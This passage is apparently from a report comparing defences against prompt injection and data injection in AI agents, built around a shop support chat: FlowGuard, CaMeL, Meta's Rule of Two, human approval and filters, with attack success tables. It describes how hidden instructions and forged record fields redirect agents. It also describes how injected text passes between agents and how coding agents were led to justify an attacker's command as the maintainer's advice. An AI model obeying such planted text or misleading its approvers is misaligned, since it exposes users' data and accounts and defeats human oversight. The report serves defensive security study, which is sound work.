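In the original design, the agent has complete access to the database and can run any Python code. It writes a query, reads the rows, writes code to analyse or plot them, and repeats this until it considers the answer good enough. An instruction in any row it reads can influence the next query or lead the agent to write code that sends data to an outside server.

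In the redesigned version, the model writes the query and the analysis code. The database runs the query, and the code turns the rows into an answer or a chart. No language model reads any database content at any step, so none can follow an instruction hidden in a product description. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs.

The agent becomes less useful because it can no longer read the results and decide to run another query. If the designers let a model judge whether the answer is sufficient, hidden instructions may be able to influence the agent again. The redesign also doesn't stop a dishonest user from requesting data he shouldn't have and receiving it in the answer, so the database permissions remain necessary.

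This design would suit a shop manager who wants to count late parcels by region. It suits Dana's chat less well, because somebody has to interpret the delivery note.

### Data flow control

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, object that secure designs often restrict agents to queries developers wrote in advance. They propose data flow control, which would let an agent write any query while the database enforces rules about the result. Ordinary access control depends on who is asking and which table they want, but a data flow rule also depends on which stored rows contributed to each row of the answer.

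Their prototype, FlowGuard, rewrites queries to enforce such rules. To prevent prompt injection, every table gets a column called `sanitized`. The database marks text written by users or agents as unsanitized until it has passed a check. This rule then applies to each table:

```
POLICY OVER orders
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The second line requires every row that contributes to a result to have passed the check, and the last line drops any result that doesn't meet this requirement. If the attacker's order contains an unchecked note, the agent never receives that note, even if the model combined several tables to retrieve it.

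The rule applies to whole rows, so an honest customer's order would also disappear until someone checked her note. The shop could avoid this by keeping notes in a separate table. The protection also depends on how good the check is. Summers and colleagues suggest validation by a user or a search for certain patterns, but a pattern search could miss a reworded instruction.

FlowGuard added almost no delay to most of the standard benchmark queries in early tests, but these tests didn't measure resistance to attacks. Rules that span several queries remain an open problem. For example, FlowGuard can drop any result based on fewer than three people, but that wouldn't stop the subtraction attack on the tax database, where each total covers many people.

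### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines two language models with software that tracks data. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, a privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the data that the tools return. It writes a program for the whole task. If Dana asks for an email about her parcel, the program might look like this:

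```python
order = find_open_order()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the delivery status", order)
send_email(to=account_email(), body=summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the order, including the note, but has no tools. If the note contains an instruction to reset an account, the model can't carry it out, and the program has no reset step. The worst the model can do is write a false summary. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply a policy, such as one that allows private data to go only to people entitled to read it.

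The policies are necessary because malicious data can cause harm even if an attacker can't change the program. Suppose the program has the quarantined model find an email address in the order and then sends the summary there. An attacker who puts his own address in the order's note will receive the summary, even though the program ran as written.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacker's text imitates the format of a record instead of giving a command, so that the model treats part of it as trusted data, such as the sender of an email. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a language model interprets punctuation loosely. In the shop, a delivery note could imitate the field that holds a customer's verified email address.

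They ran 108 such attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. For defences with a stated figure, the last column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Filter on incoming text (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% | – |
| Second model that reviews actions (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% | – |
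| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% | – |
| Random suffixes on genuine field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | 23.1% | – |
| Rules on each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many tasks. Normal tracking stopped fewer attacks, partly because a bug lost the record of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted it. Progent's rules stopped more than half of the attacks that had worked on the unprotected agent, and reduced task completion by only five percentage points.

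Other reruns show the same trade-off. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, but more than halved the number of harmless tasks the model completed. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

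Peters-Gill and colleagues give a more encouraging estimate for newer models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used no policies, so these reductions reflect the effect of separating the two models, but not of strict tracking. Better models seem to handle writing a program for data they can't see well, but these results don't show that they would also handle strict policies.

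Their applicant test also showed that a hidden instruction could pass from one agent to another even though all three agents ran CaMeL. The coordinating agent included the instruction in its summary of the applicants, which it put in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program with an extra email. In the researchers' version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. After they added a separate channel for data that passes between agents, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. A company with teams of agents like ServiceNow's would need such a channel.

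A user's request can also undo the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies turned off, the privileged model wrote a program that carried out each instruction in the file, so the attacker's text determined the actions. The Salesforce employee who told her agent to answer a stranger's questions made a similar request.

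Borrowing CaMeL's main idea may not be enough. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a simplified version of it to check the commands an agent runs on a computer, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Because of that simplification, the result is only weak evidence about the full system.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, whoever the user is. If a thief poses as Dana, the privileged model writes a program to carry out the thief's request, and only an identity check or a suitable policy can stop that program. CaMeL alone would therefore not have prevented the Instagram thefts.

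### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published less than six months before the Instagram breach, gives developers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

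An agent that needs all of them shouldn't act autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The shop's agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' messages and delivery notes, it can access customer records and the login system, and it sends reset links. A support chat has to accept untrustworthy input, and without private data the agent could answer only general questions, such as those about the returns policy.

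If the shop removes the agent's power to act, the agent can still look up orders and reply. That is safe when the user is Dana, but if the user is an impostor, the reply leaks her data. Meta's example of a public travel assistant doesn't address this, because the private information there belongs to the user. The rule works best when the user is honest and the hostile text comes from elsewhere.

So the agent may send reset links only under supervision. Staff could approve each reset, or ordinary software could validate it by sending the link only to the address on file. The rule correctly requires the shop to have a check but doesn't specify what the check should compare. Meta's recovery tool was meant to have a check, so its design could have satisfied the rule, but the check failed.

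The rule covers account takeover better than Willison's list, which addresses data theft, because the rule includes tools that change something. But developers have to count the login system as sensitive, as well as customer records. A developer who counts only the records might conclude that an agent whose one tool resets accounts has just two of the properties.

Meta applies the limit to a session, so the shop could divide the work between sessions. One would trace the parcel and be unable to change anything. A reset would run in a new session that starts with an empty context and never reads delivery notes. The agent's memory mustn't carry text from one session to the next, or a poisoned note could reach the session that does the reset. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles such as limiting an agent's rights.

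### Human approval

A person who reviews an agent's actions before they run can catch one that plainly doesn't fit the task, such as the query for secret keys in the Supabase demonstration. Approval helps less when the harmful action resembles the requested one. An employee who handles account resets expects to approve them, and a fraudulent reset contains the same fields as a legitimate one.

An impostor in the chat would approve his own request, as Costello did. Approval therefore has to come from the account's owner, through a channel the impostor doesn't control, or from an employee who has independent evidence.

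People get into the habit of approving requests quickly because almost every request is harmless. If an employee approves 200 resets a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, she will see one about every 50 working days, and until then careful reading only slows her down. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, that people stop reading requests they find annoying, and that lay users often rely too much on a program's output. In their SQL case study, they reject approval of every step as impractical because each question and each query adds requests. Meta also says that its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

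Even a careful user can make the wrong decision if the agent's explanation is wrong. Choi and colleagues forged a comment that seemed to come from a software project's maintainer and tested it on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each agent asked its user before running the attacker's command, but said the maintainer had recommended it. The researchers judged that users would probably approve, although users could have discovered the forgery by checking the original page.

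An approval request should show facts that ordinary software takes from the database, such as the account, the old email address and the new one, and leave out the model's explanation. The shop should also ask for approval only rarely. If fixed checks handle routine resets, staff can spend their time on the few customers who have lost every means of recovery.

### Training and filters

Training and filters are meant to keep the model from being misled. They are worth having because they leave fewer attacks for the other safeguards to stop. In Choi and colleagues' tests, ordinary hidden instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time on GPT-5.2 without any added defence, which they attribute to its training. But nearly half of the attacks with forged data worked on the same model.

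The filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 34.9% of 935 hidden instructions but none of the 108 forged records. AlignmentCheck, a second model that reviewed the agent's actions, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations would usually have looked in the wrong place.

Simple measures can help a weaker model. In *AgentSys*, repeating the user's task after the untrusted text cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 14.7% and hardly affected the model's work. In *INFUSE*, training was the only added defence that measurably reduced attacks. However, *CARI* (2026) notes that defences that seem effective against fixed attacks may fail against adaptive ones.

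### Attack paths and safeguards

The table applies these safeguards to the shop. "Stops" means the safeguard works even if the model obeys the attacker completely, provided the shop has built it correctly. The column on rights and checks includes fresh proof for changes to login details. The column on recovery rules assumes that the shop sends a code to an address on file.

| Attack path | Requester's rights and outside checks | Read-only database role | Recovery rules | CaMeL with policies | Human approval | Training and filters |
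|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger in the chat asks for another customer's records | Stops | No effect | No effect | Only if a policy covers it | May catch it | Reduce it |
| Stranger asks for a reset link at his own address | Stops | No effect | Stops | Only if a policy covers it | Often misses it | Little effect, because the request looks honest |
| Hidden instruction sends records to an outsider | Limits it to what the user may see | Stops copying into the database, but not other routes | No effect | Stops | May catch it | Reduce it |
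| Hidden instruction changes Dana's email address | Stops | Stops changes made through SQL | Stops if only a logged-in owner can change it | Stops | May catch it | Reduce it |
| False address in the agent's memory | Stops if the reset tool ignores memory | No effect | Stops | Only if a policy covers memory | Often misses it | Little effect, because there is no instruction |
| False address already in the customer table | No effect | No effect | Stops only with a second factor | No effect | Often misses it | No effect |
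| Dana's own email agent passes on her reset code | No effect | No effect | Stops only with a second factor outside the mailbox | Only if her email agent uses it | Only if her email agent asks her | Reduce it, if her email agent has them |
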